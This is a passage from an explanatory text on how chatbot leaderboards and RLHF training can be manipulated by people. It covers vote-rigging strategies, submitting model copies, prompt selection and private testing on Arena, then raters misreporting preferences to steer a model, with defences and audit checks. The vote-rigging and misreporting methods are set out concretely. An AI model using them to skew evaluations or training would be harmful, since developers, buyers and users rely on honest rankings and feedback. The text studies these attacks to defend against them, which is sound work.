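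| A loser could gain by leaving: issue positions, 35 candidates | 2.6% | | | 64.0% | 2.2% |
| Gain for one voter with limited information | High | | | Low | Lowest |
| Losing options a coalition could elect: film ratings, 10 losers | About 8 | Almost all | Almost all | 0.3 | |

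## Testing a chatbot leaderboard for manipulation

Arena leaderboards rank AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names and records the vote. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Companies advertise their rankings on it, and buyers and investors follow them, so a developer can profit from moving up a few places.

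Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. Models near the top have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-placed model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

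Bradley–Terry scores rank models in the same order as a Borda count when every pair of models has the same number of votes. The number of votes per pair varies on a real leaderboard, but Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that Arena reweights votes to correct for this when fitting the scores. The ranking is therefore close to a Borda count, so it should be vulnerable to both burying rivals and adding options. Raters also write the prompts, which gives them another way to favour a model.

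### How a vote can lift a model that isn't in it

Suppose A, B, C and D in the running example are models, with five votes on each pair. B leads A by 3.59 to 3.29 on the ordinary Bradley–Terry scale. Refitting after adding two votes for C over B gives A 3.06 and B 2.96, so A takes the lead even though neither new vote involves A.

B's score falls sharply because it lost two contests it was expected to win. A's score also falls, because its wins over B now count as wins over a weaker model, but it falls less. The two votes bury B, as Rater 1's misreport did in the Borda count.

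### What 10,000 added votes can do

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested these weaknesses on about 100,000 public LMArena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they tried to raise its rank by adding votes or adding copies of other models, then recomputed the ranking.

| Method | Limit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Votes chosen by recomputing the scores each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
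| Votes chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Prompts that suit the promoted model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies, then prompts | Both limits | 45 places |

In the voting tests, the program received random pairs of models and chose a winner for each, using one of two methods. In the slower method, it calculated which result would help the promoted model more. In the simpler one, it voted for the promoted model whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker of the two, to push strong rivals down. The slower method raised 23 models by more than ten places, and the simpler one raised 21. But the simpler method brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower one. Moves of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

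Copying a model raises the promoted model's rank when the promoted model beats the copied one more reliably than its rivals do. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, though most gained between one and seven places. To test the effect of prompt choice, the researchers found the language in which each model ranked highest and added more votes on prompts in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. A rater can therefore raise a model's rank by choosing prompts, even while judging every answer honestly.

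The results for copies and prompts probably overstate what someone could achieve with new votes. The researchers duplicated existing votes, along with any luck in them. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify, and adding 10,000 votes to a language with that few would repeat each one 500 times. In the researchers' regression, models whose best language had fewer votes tended to gain more, as expected if luck played a part. However, prompts grouped by broad traits such as creativity or mathematics also produced gains of up to 14 places.

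Adding ten copies of a model also adds many more votes than the other methods do. The average model took part in about 3,600 votes, so ten copies of it would add about 36,000. The 45-place gain is also exceptional. Copies and prompts together moved only nine models by more than ten places, fewer than strategic votes did alone.

The strongest predictor of how far strategic votes could move a model in the ranking was the number of models up to 50 points above it. A small rise in score moves a model past more of the other models where the ranking is crowded.

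Fleisig and colleagues worked entirely offline, and their main results assume that raters can tell which models they are judging. When the researchers varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. If that holds for Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% means more than 100,000 votes. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are easier targets.

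### Rigging votes on a larger leaderboard

Two earlier studies used about 1.7 million Arena votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues, who worked with Arena's developers, simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two being compared. The attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-placed model to first, but only 381 to move the 129th-placed model up four places, because that model had far fewer votes to begin with.

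The attacker also has to view many comparisons without voting on them. The move from fifth to first required 206,000 comparisons, equal to about 12% of the votes in the dataset. A site that counts only votes would miss most of this activity.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, removed this inefficiency by using every comparison. With 20,000 votes, their methods raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when they voted strategically only on pairs that included the target. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in a pair. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gains only slightly.

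A harder test used 25 models, about 23,000 existing votes and imperfect knowledge of which model was which. The two methods then raised a model by an average of five and three places respectively. The paper's claim that hundreds of votes can be enough therefore applies to small moves in favourable parts of the ranking.

These studies also ran offline, to avoid contaminating the real rankings. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard in this way. This offers little reassurance because a careful manipulator's votes would be hard to recognise.

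### Copies of one's own model

A developer can gain by submitting copies of the same model, even if no rater misreports and all raters share the same tastes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B to the live site for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A developer that cares only about its best place still benefits, because a second copy gives it another chance at a high score.

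Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. Suppose ten developers each submit one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. Copies also change which opponents the other models face, which can help or hurt the developer who submitted them. The researchers prove that with enough models and enough votes per pair, the extra chance outweighs this effect for any model with a real but uncertain prospect of winning.

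They then simulated votes using Arena's scores from January 1, 2026, treating those scores as exactly right. A single extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average in the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, and close to zero for the very best and worst models.

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. The site fits the scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

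If the developer of the two Aya copies had ranked the one that scored 1052 first, both copies would have received 1052. If it had ranked the other copy first, the scores would have stayed at 1069 and 1052. The developer's best score is always that of the copy it chose beforehand, so a second copy no longer gives it another chance at a higher score, even if the site doesn't know which models are copies.

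In the simulations, copying then gained almost nothing on average, though a few models still rose by up to two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate if developers ranked their own models reasonably well.

The method has several weaknesses:

- A developer may not know which of its models is better. With a badly wrong order, the correction can make the ranking worse. One variant applies the correction only when the scores' margins of error overlap, so clear evidence from raters overrides the developer.
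- A developer may misreport its order. For example, it might place its open-weight model above a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't hurt its chances in the open-weight ranking. Correcting scores separately within each ranking removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in different orders on different lists.
- A developer that can add models over time could submit copies one by one and keep placing the newest first until one gets lucky. The proof assumes that all submissions arrive together.

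### The dispute over private testing

Private testing lets a developer try several variants of a model and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. They argued that choosing the best-scoring variant inflates the published score, and that a few large companies did far more private testing than others. They acknowledged that some of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

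In a reply, Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It said the simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. The paper reports those gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

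The effect shrinks as each variant gets more votes, because the margins of error get smaller. With margins of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. If the variants really differ, some of the gain is real, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. But a variant that suits Arena's users isn't necessarily better for other purposes. Arena also correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, but readers who look only at the order would still see four models between the copies.

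The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the central complaint, that companies could test dozens of models without publishing the weaker scores. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and limiting how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three.

Arena has adopted a milder remedy. Its current policy still allows several private variants but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If the earlier votes remain in the fit, adding an equal number of new ones only halves the bias. Hays and colleagues note that excluding the private votes removes it. Arena can restrict votes by date. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it did so for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026, but the changelog doesn't give a reason.

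### What the defences achieved

Defences against false votes mostly work by raising the price. Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

(N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + preparation,

where N is the number of actions, m is the number allowed per account, and N / m is rounded up. With no defences, they put the total at about $440, nearly all of it preparation. A limit of 100 comparisons per account would force someone who needs 206,000 comparisons to obtain 2,060 accounts. Requiring a verified login makes each account dearer, and a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop automated programs) makes each action dearer. Logins may also change who votes and what they ask, and a wealthy attacker can still hire people.

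Another approach is to look for unusual voters, which Huang and colleagues do by comparing each account's votes with those expected from ordinary users. This catches someone who always backs one model and votes at random on other pairs, but not someone who follows the public ranking on those pairs. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose people who copy them, but would also make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

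Min and colleagues measured three defences:

- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote 100 times in a row cut the gain by about 80% for an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. More varied voting avoids this check.
- The test for unusual voters detected one of their two main methods. When the attacker mixed in about 20% ordinary votes, detection fell to 20%, while the gain shrank by less than 15%. The other method was hard to detect even without this change.
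- Discarding votes against any model with an expected win rate above 70% reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. But honest raters prefer the underdog in up to 30% of such comparisons, so this filter also removes real disagreement and exaggerates the favourites' lead.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest watching for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes between unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They also recommend preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting, which would hinder an attacker who waits for the target model to appear. Neither measure would reliably catch a group that spreads its false votes across many accounts.

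To resist added copies, they adapt the Dowdall rule used in Nauru. Their method first ranks the models by how many others each beats head to head. It then multiplies the wins of the model in place r by

(1 − β) + β / r,

and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the adjusted wins. When β is 0, nothing changes. When β is 1, the tenth-placed model's wins count a tenth as much as the first-placed model's.

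| β | Largest gain from copies | Mean gain | Agreement with the usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The last column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The researchers prefer a β of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the mean. A β of 0.5 lowers both the largest gain and the mean and changes the ranking less, so it may suit an operator who worries about many small gains.

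This weighting favours models that already rank highly. If the first- and tenth-placed models split their votes evenly, the first gets about 75% of the weighted wins when β is 0.75. The weighting also uses one overall ranking, whereas Nauru's rule uses each voter's own. The researchers tested it only against added copies, so its effect on strategic voting is unknown. A simpler precaution is to limit how many similar models anyone can submit at once.

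Balancing the prompts makes it harder to gain an advantage from a favourable language or subject. An operator can group the votes by language or topic and give each group a fixed share of the result, however many votes it receives. Fleisig and colleagues propose equal shares, as well as a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each additional similar prompt counts for less, but they did not measure the effect of either.

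Giving each group an equal share could make the leaderboard easier to manipulate through small groups. If 40 languages count equally, 20 Hungarian votes matter as much as 50,000 English ones, so a few false votes in Hungarian could change the overall ranking. Setting shares according to expected use and requiring a minimum number of votes per group would reduce this risk.

### Checks on an operator's own data

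An operator can run most of these tests using only the vote records. Arena has released its ranking code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which other operators can use to refit the scores.

1. **Remove one model family at a time.** Refit the scores and compare the order of the remaining models. Then remove the same number of random votes, to see how much movement is due to having less data. In the 55-model dataset, including a single family moved some models by up to four places, and random removals explained only part of this.
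2. **Simulate an attack.** Add strategic votes equal to 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the total and record how far each model rises. Crowded parts of the ranking deserve the most attention. If a small number of votes can reorder several models, show them as tied.
3. **Split a model's votes in half.** Assign its votes at random to two imaginary copies, refit the scores, and repeat many times. The gap between the copies shows how much luck affects a model with half as many votes. With the full number, the typical gap would be about 30% smaller.
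4. **Refit by prompt group.** Compare the usual ranking with one that gives languages and topics fixed shares. A model that drops sharply may owe its place to an unusual mix of prompts, although a specialist model can show the same pattern honestly.
5. **Measure each account's effect.** Calculate how often its votes help each model, including votes on pairs that don't contain that model. Compare the results with those of simulated honest raters, and repeat the check for groups of accounts that joined or voted at similar times.
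6. **Compare votes from before and after release.** If a privately tested model does worse with fresh votes, its early score may have been lucky. Refitting with only the fresh votes shows how many places that luck was worth.
7. **Look for harmless causes too.** In May 2026, Arena reported that raters in one new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the fit. An operator who skips this check could mistake either pattern for manipulation.

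## Training a model when raters may misreport

Raters who misreport their preferences in training data can change what a model does, whereas false votes on a leaderboard change its rank. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk for a developer who knows that raters disagree and tries to account for their differences. The developer describes each answer by features such as length and warmth, and uses each rater's pairwise choices to estimate how much weight that rater gives each feature. An answer's benefit to a rater is the weighted sum of its features. The developer then trains the model to maximise the raters' average benefit.

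A rater can exploit this method by pretending to dislike a feature. In one of the paper's examples, the first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer X has half a unit of each feature, and answer Y has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, X wins with a total benefit of 1 to Y's 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the two reports on feature 2 cancel out and Y wins. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the benefit of the worst-off rater.

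### Overstating a feature nobody wants

The damage can be much greater, as in this example adapted from the paper's proof. Four raters want useful answers. A fifth, who works for a shop, wants answers that mention its products. None of the five cares about headings. The largest weight a rater can report is 5.

| | Usefulness | Product mentions | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest raters (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
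| Fifth rater, true weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth rater, reported weights | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean of the reports | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Median of the reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Answer X has one unit of usefulness. Answer Y has no usefulness, one unit of headings and a tenth of a unit of product mentions. The rater who wants product mentions can get the model to give Y by overstating a wish for headings. Overstating the wish for product mentions wouldn't be enough, because Y contains so little of them. With the mean weights, Y scores 1.0 and X scores 0.8, so the model learns to give Y, and the raters' total benefit falls from 4 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single misreporting rater can destroy almost all of the achievable benefit in this way.

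A rater can fake a strong preference in pairwise comparisons just by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who gives headings a weight of 1 picks the answer with one more unit of headings 73% of the time, while a rater who gives them a weight of 5 picks it 99% of the time.

The proof assumes that the honest raters' preferences are weak compared with those the liar can report. If the developer rescaled each rater's weights to the same overall size, the four honest raters would outvote the liar four to one. But, as with scores, rescaling also inflates the weights of raters who barely care.

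### What strategyproof training costs

By treating training as an election, Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the average benefit. With k raters, any strategyproof training method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has.

1. Give each answer a feature of its own, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking.
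2. Let each rater get a benefit of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest.
3. A strategyproof training method now works as a strategyproof voting rule. If it doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that either one rater is a dictator or the method can only ever produce two of the answers.
4. A dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first. The favourite then gives a total benefit of about 1, and the second choice about k.
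5. If the method can produce only two answers, all the raters may put both near the bottom, and the benefit is close to zero.

Adding randomness to the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Suppose five raters have five different favourites but share a second choice that gives each of them a benefit of almost 1. Random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and follows that rater's preference, never picks the shared choice. It picks one of the favourites, which pleases only one rater in five, so the average benefit is about 0.2.

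The bound is therefore worst when the best answer is a compromise that nobody ranks first. In the running example, random dictatorship selects A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The average score is 0.6 × 7.6 + 0.4 × 8.2 = 7.84, or 96% of B's average.

### Taking the median of each weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that comes close to strategyproofness without a dictator, at the price of strong assumptions.

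1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's choices.
2. Around each set, mark out the range of weights that the rater's choices make plausible. More choices give a narrower range.
3. Pick one plausible set for each rater and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible pick gives a collection of plausible medians.
4. For each way the model could behave, find the plausible median under which it scores worst.
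5. Train the model to make this worst score as high as possible.

In the shop example, the median weights favour X whatever the fifth rater reports. More generally, suppose the number of raters is odd, the estimates are exact, and the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The model then raises every feature with a positive median weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, so only the signs of the medians matter. A rater who wants more of a feature can't make its median positive by pretending to want less, and exaggerating doesn't help because an honest report is already positive.

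The real guarantee is approximate, because estimation errors can change a median's sign. With probability 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of choices per rater. Four times as many choices roughly halve the bound. The factor κ is large if the pairs shown to the rater reveal little about some things the model might do. Guarantees for this kind of training usually require good data only about the best behaviour. This one requires data about any behaviour that a false report could lead to.

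Leaving aside logarithms and the quality of the pairs, the loss in average benefit is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. To double the number of raters without enlarging the second term, a developer would need four times as many choices from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The method has three serious weaknesses:

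- **Features rarely move independently.** Suppose the model can give only two answers, and Y is one unit more detailed than X but one unit less warm. Three raters weight detail and warmth at (3, 2), (1, 4) and (5, 4). The median weights are 3 and 4, so the model gives X, although the first and third raters prefer Y. If the first rater raises their weight on detail to 5, the medians become 5 and 4, and Y wins. The lie pays because the model can't add detail without losing warmth.
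- **The median can ignore a minority with a lot at stake.** The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as more raters join. Kleine Buening and colleagues state this for a broad class of distributions, but it fails for lopsided ones. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant brings a mean gain of 1.2 units, but the median is a loss of 1. If mentioning the grant is a feature, the method trains the chatbot not to do it, however many raters take part.
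- **It needs a great deal of data from each person.** The linear reward model fitted to the Habermas Machine rankings had 768 features. With that many, √(d/n) falls below 0.1 only after about 77,000 choices per rater, before multiplying by the other factors.

### Voting on one pair at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a larger family of strategyproof methods by studying a narrower problem. In their model, an AI system repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two charities to donate to. Each rater's benefit is again a weighted sum of features, and the benefits from separate choices add up.

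The system uses each rater's reported weights to work out which option they prefer in every pair, then holds a vote on each pair. It can follow the majority or pick each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Any rule works if extra support never hurts an option and an option with unanimous support always wins. A rater influences the result for each pair only through their own vote on it, so voting for the option they like less never helps them, and reporting honest weights gives them the best vote on every pair at once.

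This doesn't contradict the 1/k bound, which concerns choosing one answer from many. A chatbot can give any of a huge number of answers to a prompt, so the majority verdicts on every pair still have to be combined to choose one, and raters may again gain by misreporting at that step.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family because drawing a rater at random for each pair gives each option a probability equal to its share of the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every rater the same expected benefit, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to keep a separate model for each rater.

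They also measured how much benefit random dictatorship would lose, using preference models fitted to people's real choices. Each loss is a share of the greatest total benefit any system could achieve, on a scale where flipping a coin for every choice scores zero. The majority margin is the average gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, so it is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when opinion is evenly split.

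| Choices about | Average majority margin | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations (412 Food Rescue) | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship loses more of the benefit when people disagree more. In theory it can lose nearly all of it, because a large group with weak preferences can outvote a small group with strong opposite ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find that extreme pattern in any of the four datasets. The trolley-problem figure is the least reliable, because the preference models for that dataset predicted only 60% of held-out choices.

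### Why RLHF can look strategyproof

Under idealised conditions, ordinary RLHF is close to this family. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training pairs have the same mix as the pairs the finished system will face, a standard Bradley–Terry model gives every rater the same expected benefit as a system that settles each pair by copying a randomly drawn rater's choice. The copying system is a strategyproof vote on each pair if raters always choose the option they prefer, and a random dictatorship if each rater also has the same share of the labels on every pair.

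Real raters sometimes choose the option they like less, so they can exaggerate a preference by choosing the option they like more often than they honestly would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who prefers one option by 1 unit would honestly choose it 73% of the time. If that rater is one of five with equal weight and always chooses it instead, the option's share of the votes rises by about 5 percentage points. RLHF becomes strategyproof only in the limit where every rater is perfectly consistent, which leaves no room to exaggerate.

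That limit can hold even though RLHF rewards rank answers as a Borda count does and the Borda count is easy to manipulate. This is because the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse uses the rewards to match vote shares, whereas a Borda election always picks the option with the most points.

Suppose a system draws two of the running example's four answers at random and chooses between them with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. Because the model's predicted wins for each answer equal its actual wins, the system picks each answer in proportion to its Borda points: B 40% of the time, A 37%, C 20% and D 3%. If Rater 1 buries B, the system picks B less often, but B's lost probability goes to C and D, which Rater 1 likes even less. In a Borda election, the same misreport makes A win outright.

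The next table shows the average benefit, measured by Rater 1's sincere scores, for each way of using the rewards. The two RLHF rows are calculated for a starting model that gives all four answers equally often.

| How the system uses the rewards | Rater 1 is sincere | Rater 1 buries B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches vote shares on random pairs | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| RLHF with β = 1 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| RLHF with β = 10 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
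| Always gives the top-scored answer | 7.0 | 10.0 |

Burying hurts Rater 1 when optimisation is weak and helps when it is strong, because a larger β magnifies the gaps between rewards. A developer who trains a chatbot this way can't rely on the strategyproofness result.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give each answer a reward, implements a voting rule known as maximal lotteries. Write M(x, y) for the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p, which gives each answer a probability, is maximal if

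Σ p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y) ≥ 0

for every other lottery q. On average, then, no other lottery beats it in pairwise comparisons.

The maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 100%. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner, and Raters 4 and 5 can't change that by misreporting. When three options form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example with 23 rankings, where three voting rules elected three different options, A gets 27%, B 64% and C 9%.

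Cycles give raters an opportunity to misreport. In the paper's example, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Each colour beats one other by two to one, so the lottery gives each a one-third chance. A small language model trained on 2,048 simulated choices based on these preferences named each colour about a third of the time. A model trained with standard RLHF named green every time.

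Suppose Ana values red at 10, blue at 7 and green at 0. The lottery is worth 5.7 to her on average. If she falsely ranks blue first, blue beats both other colours and is certain to be chosen, which is worth 7 to her. Maximal lotteries must sometimes reward misreporting, because they don't have the form that Gibbard's theorem requires of random voting rules that never do. The paper doesn't examine how often raters could exploit this.

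The welfare guarantee for Nash learning, which keeps distortion at the lowest possible level, assumes that raters' choices follow their true utilities. It is therefore of little use for predicting what happens when raters misreport.

### Limiting what a group can gain

Another approach is to limit how much a group can gain by misreporting, while accepting that it may still gain something. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start with a near tie. If 51% of raters prefer X and 49% prefer Y, both Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model always give X, but they always give Y if just over 1% of the raters switch sides.

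Their standard applies to a group of raters with the same favourite. If the group makes up a share w of all raters, no misreport by the group may raise the probability of its favourite above

γ₁ × w + γ₂,

where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. When γ₁ is 1, the limit is the group's exact share. When γ₁ is 0.8, a group of 10% can get at most 28%. The Borda count and maximal lotteries fail this test for every choice of γ₁ and γ₂, while random dictatorship passes the strictest version.

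Random dictatorship uses each rater's favourite, which may be impossible to work out from pooled pairwise choices. Suppose half the raters rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is then evenly split. Every pair is also evenly split if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of favourites are consistent with the data. The share of raters who have an answer as their favourite can't exceed the share who prefer it to any one rival. In the running example, this limits A to 60%, B to 40%, and C and D to zero. Because the shares must total 100%, A's must be exactly 60% and B's exactly 40%. Often the data allow a range of shares, and the method builds a mix of answers that stays close to that range. According to the paper, this meets the standard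 without the developer having to know who belongs to which group. An adjustable setting controls the trade-off between proportionality and choosing the Condorcet winner.

Individual raters may still gain by misreporting under this standard. A proportional model is also poorly suited to safety. If 2% of raters want a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison, strict proportionality would let it do so 2% of the time. The approach makes more sense for differences of taste among acceptable answers.

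Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a different kind of protection, a floor below which no rater's benefit may fall. It prevents the worst outcomes for individuals, but protecting a few people who would otherwise fall below the floor can make the result much worse for everyone else. The floor also rewards exaggeration. Suppose it is set at a loss of 2 units. A rater who loses 1 unit gets no help, but a rater who triples the reported strength of their preferences appears to lose 3 units, and the developer has to move the model towards that rater's wishes.

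### Paying for honest reports

Payments can make honest reporting a rater's best strategy by changing how much the rater gains from getting their preferred outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals that adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method from auctions, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others.

Suppose one point in the running example is worth one dollar to every rater. With honest scores, B wins 41 to 38. Without Rater 5, A would have won, and the other four raters would have had a total of 38 points instead of 31. Rater 5 therefore pays the $7 difference, which is worthwhile because Rater 5 values B $10 more than A. The other raters pay nothing because none of them changes the result.

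If Rater 1 now lowers B's score from 7 to 3, A wins by 38 to 37. The other four raters gave A 28 points and B 34, so Rater 1 pays $6 for a result worth only $3 more and ends up worse off than if they had reported honestly.

Two raters acting together can avoid the charge. If Raters 1 and 2 both give B a 0, A wins by 38 to 27. With either rater removed, A would still win by 28 to 27, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays. The scheme also requires a given score to represent the same amount of money for every rater. Developers normally pay raters, so they would have to deduct the charges from their fees. Kleine Buening and colleagues say financial incentives are often impractical.

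Hao and Duan propose rewarding raters with influence, by giving more weight over time to those whose answers prove accurate. This may suit questions with a right answer, but when raters disagree about values, it is unclear what accuracy would mean.

Some auction developers train a neural network to set payments and test it by measuring regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a weak search for profitable lies can underestimate regret, so a rule that looks safe in training may fail against a better attack. The same problem can arise when a developer tests a reward model by simulating dishonest raters.

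### How serious the threat is

Wojtowicz and colleagues say misreporting is not a major issue for chatbots and other current AI platforms, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues are more worried and suggest that raters might misreport to make a language model favour their own views. Neither paper cites a documented case of a rater doing so.

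The lack of known cases of misreporting is only weak evidence of safety, because strategic ratings can look like sincere ones. But ordinary labelling work gives raters little reason to misreport. They judge answers privately, often don't know how the developer will use the results, and are each a small part of a large group. In the Bonn experiment, even people who could earn money by burying an option, or ranking it insincerely low, buried it in less than a fifth of cases unless they could see the other ballots.

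The risk is greater in three situations:

- **Raters have a stake in the result.** A recipient of food donations who helps to train the system that allocates them has a clear reason to exaggerate. The same is true of a company whose staff rate answers about its products.
- **Few people judge each topic.** A rater with little influence over the whole model may supply most of the judgements in a rare language or on a specialised subject.
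- **Anyone can contribute.** Public feedback lets organised groups take part and lets one person use many accounts, as the leaderboard studies assume.

Where none of these applies, careless ratings are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones, and there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of a strategyproof method. A food charity or hospital that asks interested parties to help allocate scarce resources has much more reason to consider one.

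Strategyproof methods also don't prevent manipulation of who the raters are, because they take the list of raters as given. If the developer in the running example never recruits Rater 5 and the remaining raters are honest, A wins the Borda count by 11 to 9 and the range vote by 38 to 31. Under random dictatorship with five raters, one who registers a second account raises their chance of deciding the answer from 20% to 33%. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that standard RLHF already sets people's voting weights through who enters the pool of raters, usually without anyone stating those weights. They prove that random dictatorship is strategyproof for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that give nearly all the power to one group.
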